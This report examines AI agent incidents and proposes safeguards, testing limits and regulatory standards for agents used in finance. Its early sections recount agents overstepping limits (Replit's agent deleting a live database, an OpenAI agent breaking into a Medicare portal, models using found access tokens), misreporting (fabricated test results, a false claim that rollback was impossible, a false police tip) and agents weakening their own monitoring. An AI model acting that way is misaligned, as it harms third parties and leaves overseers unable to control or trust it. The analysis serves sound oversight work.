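Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". An agent's own account is weak evidence of why it acted, and other things this agent wrote were false. It produced fake data and test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly.

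Replit then began separating customers' development databases from their live ones and made rollbacks safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised a mode in which the agent could plan changes but not make them. Separation is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction, because an agent that can reach only a test database can't delete the live one. But it wouldn't be enough for the hypothetical lender, whose agent has to use the live payment system to do its job.

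### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, partly from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

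OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. It began reviewing billions of past runs in July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

The notice went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

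OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Australian government also lost time, but it could not have started responding until OpenAI told it about the incident.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. It submitted the form without a name or contact details.

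The police website marked the tip as spam, and detectives never received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic gives the second date as 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip and then found it in the website's records. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

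Anthropic's instructions, which ABC News quotes, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive. Sending a tip arguably broke none of these rules. A list of prohibitions leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of, whereas a list of permitted actions would have stopped the model unless submitting forms was on it.

### Anthropic's explanation and remedies

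Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. In one case, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

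Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The murder tip doesn't fit this explanation well, since nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment and changing how it trains its models, though it concedes that training alone is not yet enough. Anthropic tested its new blocking software on the cases in the report, and the software stopped all of them. It needed to pass this test, but the test was easy because the developers already knew what to look for.

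Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remedies reduce the rate of incidents.

The first explanation of an incident can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into three organisations' systems during tests. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. On 30 July Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it listed an operational failure and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness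 to do harm to complete a narrow task. Fixing only the internet settings would have left those two faults in place.

### An incident playbook

An incident playbook is a rehearsed written procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and repairing a failure. Knight Capital had none in 2012. The three agent cases suggest eight steps, and the table shows how the first six went:

| Step | Replit | Medicare | Philadelphia |
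|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger and severity | Customer discovered the loss | Failed: up to 54 days to detect | Failed: 72 days to detect |
| 2. Halting the agent | Failed: nothing enforced the freeze | Failed: nobody knew there was anything to halt | Failed, for the same reason |
| 3. Withdrawing access | Failed: the agent could still delete live data | Too late to prevent the breach | Too late to prevent the tip |
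| 4. Preserving records | At risk: a rollback also discards the conversation with the agent | Worked: old records revealed the breach | Worked: old records revealed the tip |
| 5. Reversing the action | Worked, despite the agent's advice | Impossible for data already read | Not needed: the site marked the tip as spam |
| 6. Notifying those affected | Customer already knew | Failed: at least 29 more days, then a general inbox | Slow: 9 more days |

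The hypothetical lender should list in advance the events that trigger the playbook, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the loan application or any use of a password the lender did not issue. It should rate severity by what the agent could have done as well as by the damage so far. The Medicare agent apparently saw no patient records, but an agent that can run commands on a government server is a serious problem regardless of what it reads.

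The person on duty needs the authority to halt the agent without asking a manager. If a lender pays out $300,000 an hour, a 20-minute halt over a false alarm delays $100,000 of loans, which is inconvenient but recoverable. Anthropic handled this step well in July, when it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review found suspicious records, a day before it had identified the three incidents.

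**Withdrawing access.** Revoking the agent's own passwords and tokens may not be enough to stop it. The Medicare agent needed no account, and some of Anthropic's models used access tokens they had found on other people's websites. The lender therefore also has to cut the agent's network connection and tell the owners of any credentials the agent found elsewhere to cancel them.

Staff should copy the logs before they undo an agent's changes. Replit warned in its documentation that a rollback discards the AI conversation as well as the database changes, so a customer in a hurry to recover the data could erase the evidence of what went wrong.

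To reverse an agent's actions, the lender's staff should use a tested restore procedure and a list of which payments their bank can still recall. They should not ask the agent what can be undone, because Replit's agent was wrong about this.

**Notifying those affected.** Before its investigation ends, the company running the agent should send a first notice to a person who can act on it. The company may have to correct the notice later, but the recipient can start fixing the vulnerability. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, four days after its review began. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and neither the Philadelphia police nor Services Australia had noticed anything either. The company running the agent may be the only one that knows, so a delay leaves those affected unprotected.

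To reproduce the fault, the lender replays the recorded case with outside connections switched off, so that the test can't send a second payment. The fault may still be present even if one replay runs cleanly.

Before restart, the agent must pass tests on the original case, on variations the repair team has not seen, and on a large number of ordinary cases. Somebody should set the pass mark before the tests begin. Anthropic's condition that monitoring must "reliably" catch such behaviour is sensible but sets no numerical threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

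### Binding deadlines for banks

Financial firms already face deadlines for reporting serious technology failures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Since 2022, US regulators have required banks to report such failures within 36 hours.

| | DORA | US 36-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred |
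| Later reports | An update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the update | None |
| Recipient | The firm's financial supervisor | The bank's main federal regulator |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it. By then, a firm subject to DORA would have filed two reports on a major incident and had only a few days left to file the third. Staged reporting addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting, because the first report needs only the basic facts and the cause can be left until the last. Anthropic's nine-day delay was six times the US reporting limit.

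Neither rule applied to OpenAI or Anthropic in these cases, because they are not financial firms and the incidents did not happen at one. If the lender were an EU bank, DORA would apply only to major incidents. The failure normally has to affect a critical service and also meet at least two other tests, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's customers or costing over €100,000. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly froze the accounts of 12,000 of its 100,000 payment customers, and fixing it cost €150,000. The bank would probably have to report that incident, but not an isolated €3,000 payment to the wrong person. Smaller failures with the same apparent cause can count together if they recur within six months.

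The US rule is narrower. It covers incidents that seriously disrupt services to a material share of a bank's customers, threaten a material loss to the business or endanger financial stability. Freezing 12% of accounts would probably qualify, but a large bank that lost $2 million to fraudsters might not have to report it. The definition also requires actual harm to a computer system or the information in it. If an agent approves bad loans while every system runs normally, a bank could argue that no computer-security incident occurred.

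These deadlines do little to prevent slow detection. The US deadline runs from when the bank determines that it has had a serious incident, and DORA's from when the firm becomes aware of or classifies one. OpenAI could have spent up to 54 days unaware of the breach, and Anthropic 72 days unaware of the tip, without missing either deadline. DORA separately requires firms to have ways to detect unusual activity promptly, but sets no time limit. A minimum standard for agents would need its own time limit for detection, tested with staged incidents.

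The rules also require incidents to be reported to supervisors, who may not be the people harmed. Under DORA, a firm must tell its customers without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests, but non-customers, such as a police department, have no such right. Serious incident reports under the AI Act also go to the authorities, within 15 days at most, and cover only high-risk systems.

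### Can a person supervise thousands of actions?

Human-on-the-loop supervision depends on a person noticing a problem in time. The Philadelphia tip took seconds to send and was one action among a vast number of harmless ones. If checking one of the lender's decisions takes five minutes, one person can check 96 in an eight-hour day. The agent makes 5,000 a day, so the lender would need about 52 reviewers to check them all and would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

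Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of model runs. At five minutes per record, reading them all would take about 22,000 people a full year. Software first picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access. Reading those would still have taken more than 400 people a full year, so Claude reviewed them instead.

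Sampling can make human supervision practical if errors are common. If 2% of the lender's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one error. But sampling is poor at finding rare events. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone who read a random 1% of those runs would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and someone who read 10% would more likely than not have missed them all.

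Automated alerts are better for rare events because they can check every action. Simple rules would have covered much of what went wrong in these cases. Such rules would hold any form addressed to a police force, block the deletion of live data during a freeze, and raise an alarm when an agent runs commands on an outside server. None of them requires software to judge the agent's intentions. The rule has to hold an irreversible action until a person approves it.

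Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed a set of records that included a fourth break-in, dating from January. The company found those records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The larger search then found all four known incidents and no others as serious. This result is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

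OpenAI has also reported that some of its agents weakened the monitoring of their activity, so alerts and logs should be kept on systems the agent can't change. To test its alerts, the lender can plant fake incidents among the ordinary records without telling the monitoring team which ones are fake. It can then count how many the team catches and how quickly. If the team catches 46 of 50 within two minutes, an examiner can weigh that result against how much money the agent can send in two minutes.

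## Industrial safety systems: failure limits set by consequence

A monitoring team that catches 46 of 50 planted incidents misses 8% of them, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants face the same question about emergency shutdown equipment. Their main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets stricter failure limits for equipment that has to remove more risk.

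### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A safety function is an action that equipment must take to prevent an accident, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, for example by storing less of a dangerous chemical. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, calls such measures "of primary importance". For each hazard that remains, engineers estimate how often it would cause an accident and how bad the accident would be, then decide how often they could tolerate one. The safety function must reduce the estimated frequency to that tolerable level.

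Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints an IEC explanation, gives the formula for equipment that rarely has to act:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Suppose a reactor's control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once every five years, which could cause an explosion that kills two workers. The company decides it could tolerate one such explosion in 10,000 years. Its shutdown system must then fail on no more than one in 2,000 demands, because 1/10,000 ÷ 1/5 = 1/2,000.

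That puts the system in the third of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek (2026), a testing company, reproduces the limits:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 1,140 to 11,400 years |
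| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | One in 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The per-demand limits apply to functions that are needed no more than once a year, and the hourly limits apply to those needed more often or continuously. The levels resemble the OCC's risk tiers for banks, except that each level has a numerical failure limit.

Other protection can lower the required level. If a separate relief valve would prevent nine in ten of the explosions, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail in one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. A person can count as protection too, but HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, or at best one time in 100 where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. A lender whose only safeguard is a person watching the agent should probably not claim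 more protection than that.

The formula works only if the shutdown system is independent of the control system. Suppose the two share a pressure sensor, and faults in that sensor cause 5% of the dangerous pressure rises. The shutdown system would miss all of those, so the company could expect an explosion about once a century instead of once in 10,000 years.

Regular testing matters as much as good design. Suppose the hypothetical lender's kill switch silently breaks about once in ten years. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the switch is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4%, moving the switch from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range without new engineering.

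Choosing the tolerable accident rate is the least scientific step, and IEC 61508 leaves it to each industry. Some companies use a chart called a risk graph instead of a calculation. One possible result from the risk graph in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* is that a single electronic system is not sufficient, however good it is.

### How many clean tests a limit needs

If a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

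p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eight clean runs of one task, as in the pass^8 measure, rule out only failure rates above about 31% on that task. Stricter limits need many more tests, and someone has to check the answers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests | Checking time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
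| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

If one test fails, the tester needs about 47,000 tests, instead of 30,000, to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

The lender's agent makes 5,000 decisions a day, so 30,000 tests equal six days of its work. An agent that only just met the limit would still make a bad decision every two days, or 125 in a year of 250 working days. To lower the limit to one a year, the lender would need 3.75 million clean tests. It could run them on many computers at once, but checking the answers by hand would take one person more than 150 years.

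The result also depends on whether failures are counted per decision or per hour. An agent that makes one bad decision in 20,000 would be in the SIL 4 range if the lender counted failures per demand. But at 625 decisions an hour, it makes a bad one every 32 hours on average, which is about 3,000 times the rate SIL 1 allows. The hourly limits are the right comparison for an agent that works all day, and a standard with only a per-decision limit would make such an agent look much safer than it is.

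### The limits of testing

Testing can't establish very high reliability because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, roughly what aircraft makers aim for. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

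*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a simple rule for a tester who has no other evidence: a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the common ones turn up first. For one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold.

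A lender doesn't need the reliability of an aircraft, so these results are no reason to give up on numerical limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that people wrongly credit them with proposing a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The failure rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They add that cheap computing has made long tests feasible, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the answer key are right. If one answer in 1,000 in the key is wrong, the lender can't use the tests to show that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 decisions.

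The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that is easy to break. A good overall result can hide a high failure rate in one group. If 30 of the lender's 30,000 test cases involve self-employed applicants, the tests show only that the agent fails on fewer than one in ten of those cases.

The tests must be independent too. Rewording 300 applications to make 30,000 cases may give little more evidence than the original 300. Backup systems can also lack independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, which the researchers then ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

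A lender that uses a second AI model to check the first should expect the two to fail on some of the same cases. Suppose the first model is wrong in one decision in 1,000 and the checker misses one error in 100. If their errors were independent, one decision in 100,000 would be wrong and go undetected. If the checker instead missed half of the first model's errors because both failed on the same cases, the figure would be one in 2,000.

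Fraudsters break the assumptions on purpose. Random tests may never include the one document in a million that fools the agent, but a fraudster can search for it and then use it every day, so no number of passed tests can establish how often the agent will fail under attack. The draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but mostly leaves the defences to separate security standards, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a notice from BSI, the UK's standards body.

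Updates are probably the most expensive problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse it could make the software. Testers can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time. If a supplier changes the lender's model every month, repeating the 30,000 tests each time would take about 15 people working full-time to check the answers.

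### Keeping the AI outside the safety function

Engineers usually avoid these problems by designing the system so that its safety does not depend on the complicated part. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, which are easier to analyse. They cite UK nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must get it from something else.

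The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three ways to combine AI with safety functions. Engineers can use AI inside the safety function, use a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design the safety function. The second is the cautious choice for a system already in use.

The lender could put a small conventional program, a payment gate, between its agent and the bank. The gate would reject any payment above $5,000 or to an account that isn't in the loan application. Suppose the agent proposes such a payment in at most one decision in 1,000, and the gate lets through at most one in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, about one decision in a million leads to a wrong payment of this kind. The lender can support each figure with 3,000 clean tests, so it needs 6,000 instead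 of 3 million. (The combined confidence is somewhat below 95%.)

The gate's test results are also easy to check, because the gate should reject every test payment. The results remain valid when the supplier updates the model, as long as the gate itself doesn't change. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that has to act once a month and takes a tenth of a second per test could in theory be tested against even their one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. They doubted that many real-time systems were like this, but a payment gate can be tested almost as fast.

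To be independent, the gate must read the account number from the original application, not the agent's summary. It must also block all payments if it breaks. With five bad proposals a day, a gate that failed open would let one through within hours, long before a monthly test revealed the fault.

Like a payment cap, a gate can't detect a fraudulent loan that looks ordinary. Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safe, but a lender has no equally safe option when its agent suspects fraud and tries to freeze an account. Blocking the freeze may leave a thief with access to the account, and allowing it may lock out an innocent customer. The lender could cap the number of freezes per hour and have each one expire after a day unless a person confirms it.

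### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Cybersecurity agencies have taken a similar view of AI in plants. CISA, the US cyber agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The document covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there because it may be unreliable and can invent information.

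The agencies don't oppose AI in plants altogether. They describe established and potential uses such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance, and expect language models mostly in business networks, away from the controls. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice. Owners should also:

- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems
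- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of users and other machines
- send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI standing access to the network

Staff can return to manual control only if they still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose those skills. A lender that replaces its loan officers with an AI agent has the same problem when it uses the kill switch.

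The advice is voluntary and contains no failure limits. The agencies give an example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, in which they set numerical targets for downtime and maintenance costs but ask only that false alarms be "rare". They also note that current AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

The 2024 ISO/IEC report describes methods and risks, but a planned three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements as a project in May 2024, and comments on a draft of the worked examples closed in April 2026.

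The third edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. BSI's notice describes three classes of software. Roughly, engineers can verify class I with existing methods and class II with additional ones, but they don't yet have adequate methods for class III. The new edition would cover class I software, and class II software that also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the notice mentions safety integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. An agent built on a large language model may well belong in class III.

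The new edition would also specify how independent safety assessors must be. Independence matters because following the standard doesn't prove that a system meets its failure limit. Much of IEC 61508 consists of recommended practices for each level, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still disagreed about what following those practices showed.

### Do numerical limits suit money and fairness?

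Engineers could in principle use these levels for financial losses. IEC 61508 is mainly about harm to people and the environment, but the draft says it could also apply where a failure has serious economic consequences. A related standard for the process industries, IEC (2016), has a section on risk graphs for damage to assets, though these are more likely to be physical equipment, such as pumps, than money.

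Financial harm differs from an explosion because the lender can often reverse part of it. A limit should therefore start from the loss that remains after recovery. Suppose the lender will tolerate $50,000 a year in wrong payments of $5,000 each:

| | Most of the money recovered | Nothing recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per wrong payment | $1,400 | $5,000 |
| Wrong payments tolerated per year | 36 | 10 |
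| Limit, at 1.25 million decisions a year | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Clean tests | 105,000 | 375,000 |

Better recovery makes the limit easier to meet and may cost less than a better model. But a limit on the average doesn't protect the lender against one fault that repeats across thousands of payments, as Knight Capital's did across trades, so the lender still needs a hard limit on the total.

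The lender can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has less right to decide how many customers it may wrongly lock out of their accounts, because those customers bear the harm and never agreed to the limit. A regulator would have to set that limit, or at least approve it.

The method works poorly for unfairness because, as in the Upstart case, there may be no single failure to count. A tester could check 30,000 decisions one by one, find no errors and still miss a gap in approval rates. A payment gate would also miss it because it checks one application at a time.

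A regulator can still set a limit across many decisions, such as Relman Colfax's 0.90 approval ratio. Software could suspend the model when the ratio falls below it. By then the lender would already have refused many people, and the loan officers who took over might be no fairer. The lender would also need to reconsider the refused applications, which it can do only if it kept them.

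## Proposals for a common standard: regulators, certifiers and insurers

Finance has no agreed standard that sets failure limits for AI agents in the way IEC 61508 does for shutdown equipment. Regulators, industry groups and an insurance start-up have proposed more general standards. The proposals overlap considerably, but they differ in what evidence they accept, who checks it and what happens to a firm that fails to meet the standard.

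### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Four concern how the whole firm governs AI, six cover a system's development and use, and two address cyber and supplier risks. The FSB (2026) said it did not intend them as an international standard, and it describes them as a "menu" on its consultation page.

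Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the six lifecycle practices, which run from assessing a system's importance and risks to keeping people in charge of it. The hypothetical lender would have to work out how much harm its loan agent could do, choose a suitable model and check the applicants' data. It would also have to be able to explain a refusal, track errors after launch and give someone the means to step in.

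The consultation defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. This definition would exclude a simple script that pays invoices, even though the script can send money to the wrong account just as quickly.

Stephen T, drawing on experience in fraud prevention, notes in *Response to Consultation* that the risks the FSB identifies for agents include unauthorised actions, erroneous actions and disruption to connected systems. Another is memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on. The FSB also warns that several agents may interact in unexpected ways. Ramasamy S, in *Response to Consultation*, wanted more detail on the points where one agent hands work to another. Suppose one of the lender's agents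 reports "income confirmed" and a second takes this to mean "loan approved". Each agent could pass its own tests, and the lender would find the fault only by testing them together.

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB. The trade association GFMA (2026) asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive requirements. *Response to Consultation*, by the consultancy RGP, points out that detailed case studies support the benefits of AI, while the risks appear mostly as general bullet points.

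AIUC, the insurance start-up, wanted examples of acceptable proof. Respondents also called for a standard evidence record and common incident categories. An evidence record would be a fixed list of items that a firm could show to anyone checking its systems, such as an agent's permissions, its test results and the date of its last kill-switch test. A bank supervised in ten countries could then prepare one file instead of ten. Common categories would let supervisors add up incidents across firms. At present, if a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, one bank might record it as a fraud loss and another as a software error.

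Some respondents would profit from stricter demands for proof. AIUC sells insurance and publishes a standard for agents. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* calls the company an "independent AI assurance provider", and other respondents sell testing or compliance software. Their requests may still be right, since Knight Capital's written assurances were worth very little. But regulators should ask whether a bank could meet a proposed requirement with its own evidence and a government examiner. A bank could meet a requirement for a standard evidence record this way, but not a requirement for a private certificate.

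The Bank of Japan announced the FSB's final report on 16 October 2026 in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について*. The report still has 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The FSB has no power over individual firms, so a bank that ignores a practice faces consequences only if its own supervisor adopts it. Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

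### Singapore's guidelines and the MindForge toolkit

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, explicitly include AI agents, which US model guidance leaves out. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on lifecycle controls and staff capability a year later.

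A firm is also accountable for AI it buys from a supplier (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). MAS will consult again in 2027 on further guidance on AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). It is already working with the industry on safeguards for them (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

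MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence. But MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk, so ignoring them can count against the firm. The OCC's examiner framework creates no such expectations for US banks.

MAS also published a toolkit from Project MindForge in March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners wrote it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* explains that the toolkit's handbook combines practical guidance with participants' case studies. Firms that run these systems know which controls are workable, but they also have a reason to recommend the controls they already use.

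The process starts with an inventory. If the hypothetical lender were in Singapore, its entry for the loan agent would need to cover the model, every tool the agent can use, the $5,000 limit, the supplier and the person responsible. When the supplier announces a security flaw, the lender can then find every affected agent without asking each department.

The next step is a risk rating, for which MAS's November 2025 draft asked firms to consider the impact of a failure, the complexity of the AI and how heavily the firm relies on it. The loan agent would rate high on impact because it can pay out money and freeze accounts, and high on reliance because no loan officer approves its decisions. Having an officer approve them would reduce the reliance but not the impact. If the lender later raised the loan limit to $20,000, it would have to rate the agent again.

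Someone other than the developers should test the agent together with its tools before launch. One test case is a payment system that sends the money but fails to confirm it. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failed payment will pay the applicant twice. Testing only whether the agent approves the right people would not reveal this error.

After launch, the lender has to choose thresholds for its alerts. Suppose the agent normally freezes ten accounts a day, and the freezes are independent of each other. An alert set at 20 or more freezes a day would go off by chance slightly more than once a year. If a model update doubled the average to 20 a day, the alert would have a 53% chance of going off on the first day and a 78% chance within two days. A threshold of 60 would probably never detect the change. MAS leaves firms to decide how best to meet its expectations, so a supervisor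 would need to ask how the lender chose the threshold.

### Two American additions

In February 2026, the US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in finance. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that also responded to the FSB, developed it with financial firms. It adapts NIST's general framework into 230 control objectives, and more of them apply as a firm uses AI more heavily. Its most useful addition is a guide with examples of controls and of evidence that they work, which is close to what AIUC asked the FSB for. The framework is voluntary, and firms mostly assess themselves.

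Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products for US consumers, has used its Fair Digital Finance Framework to compare payment apps on matters such as safety, privacy and transparency. Its testers don't need permission or money from the companies they assess. They can check whether a customer can easily dispute a payment, but they can't see a company's logs or find out how often its agent goes wrong.

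### Certifying a company or an agent

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company must assess its AI risks and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that the company has these processes and follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

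The certifier doesn't measure how well any particular system works, so a customer can't infer from the certificate that the lender's agent works well. The lender could assess the agent's risks every quarter, record the results, and be certified even if the agent wrongly refused one in five good applicants. The certificate still has some value, because a company without an inventory or a process for fixing faults is unlikely to control its agents well.

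AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is closer to a product standard. It covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Its requirements include restricting unsafe tool calls, logging what the agent does and having a plan for failures. Outside testers also try to make the agent misbehave, for example by tricking it into using a prohibited tool. For a payment agent, this testing matters far more than having a policy on tool use.

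A certificate lasts a year, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC accredits the auditors, the first of which was Schellman, which also audits information security. AIUC revises the standard regularly, which suits a fast-changing technology but makes certificates from different dates harder to compare. The standard is for agents in general, so the lender would still need its own tests for unfair refusals.

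| Proposal | Evidence | Who checks | If a firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | Left largely to the firm | A national supervisor, if it adopts them | No direct penalty |
| MAS guidelines | Inventory, risk ratings, tests and monitoring | The firm, then MAS | MAS may judge the firm to be riskier |
| Treasury framework | Records and test results for each control | Mostly the firm | No direct penalty |
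| Consumer Reports | Tests of the product as a customer sees it | Consumer Reports | Bad publicity |
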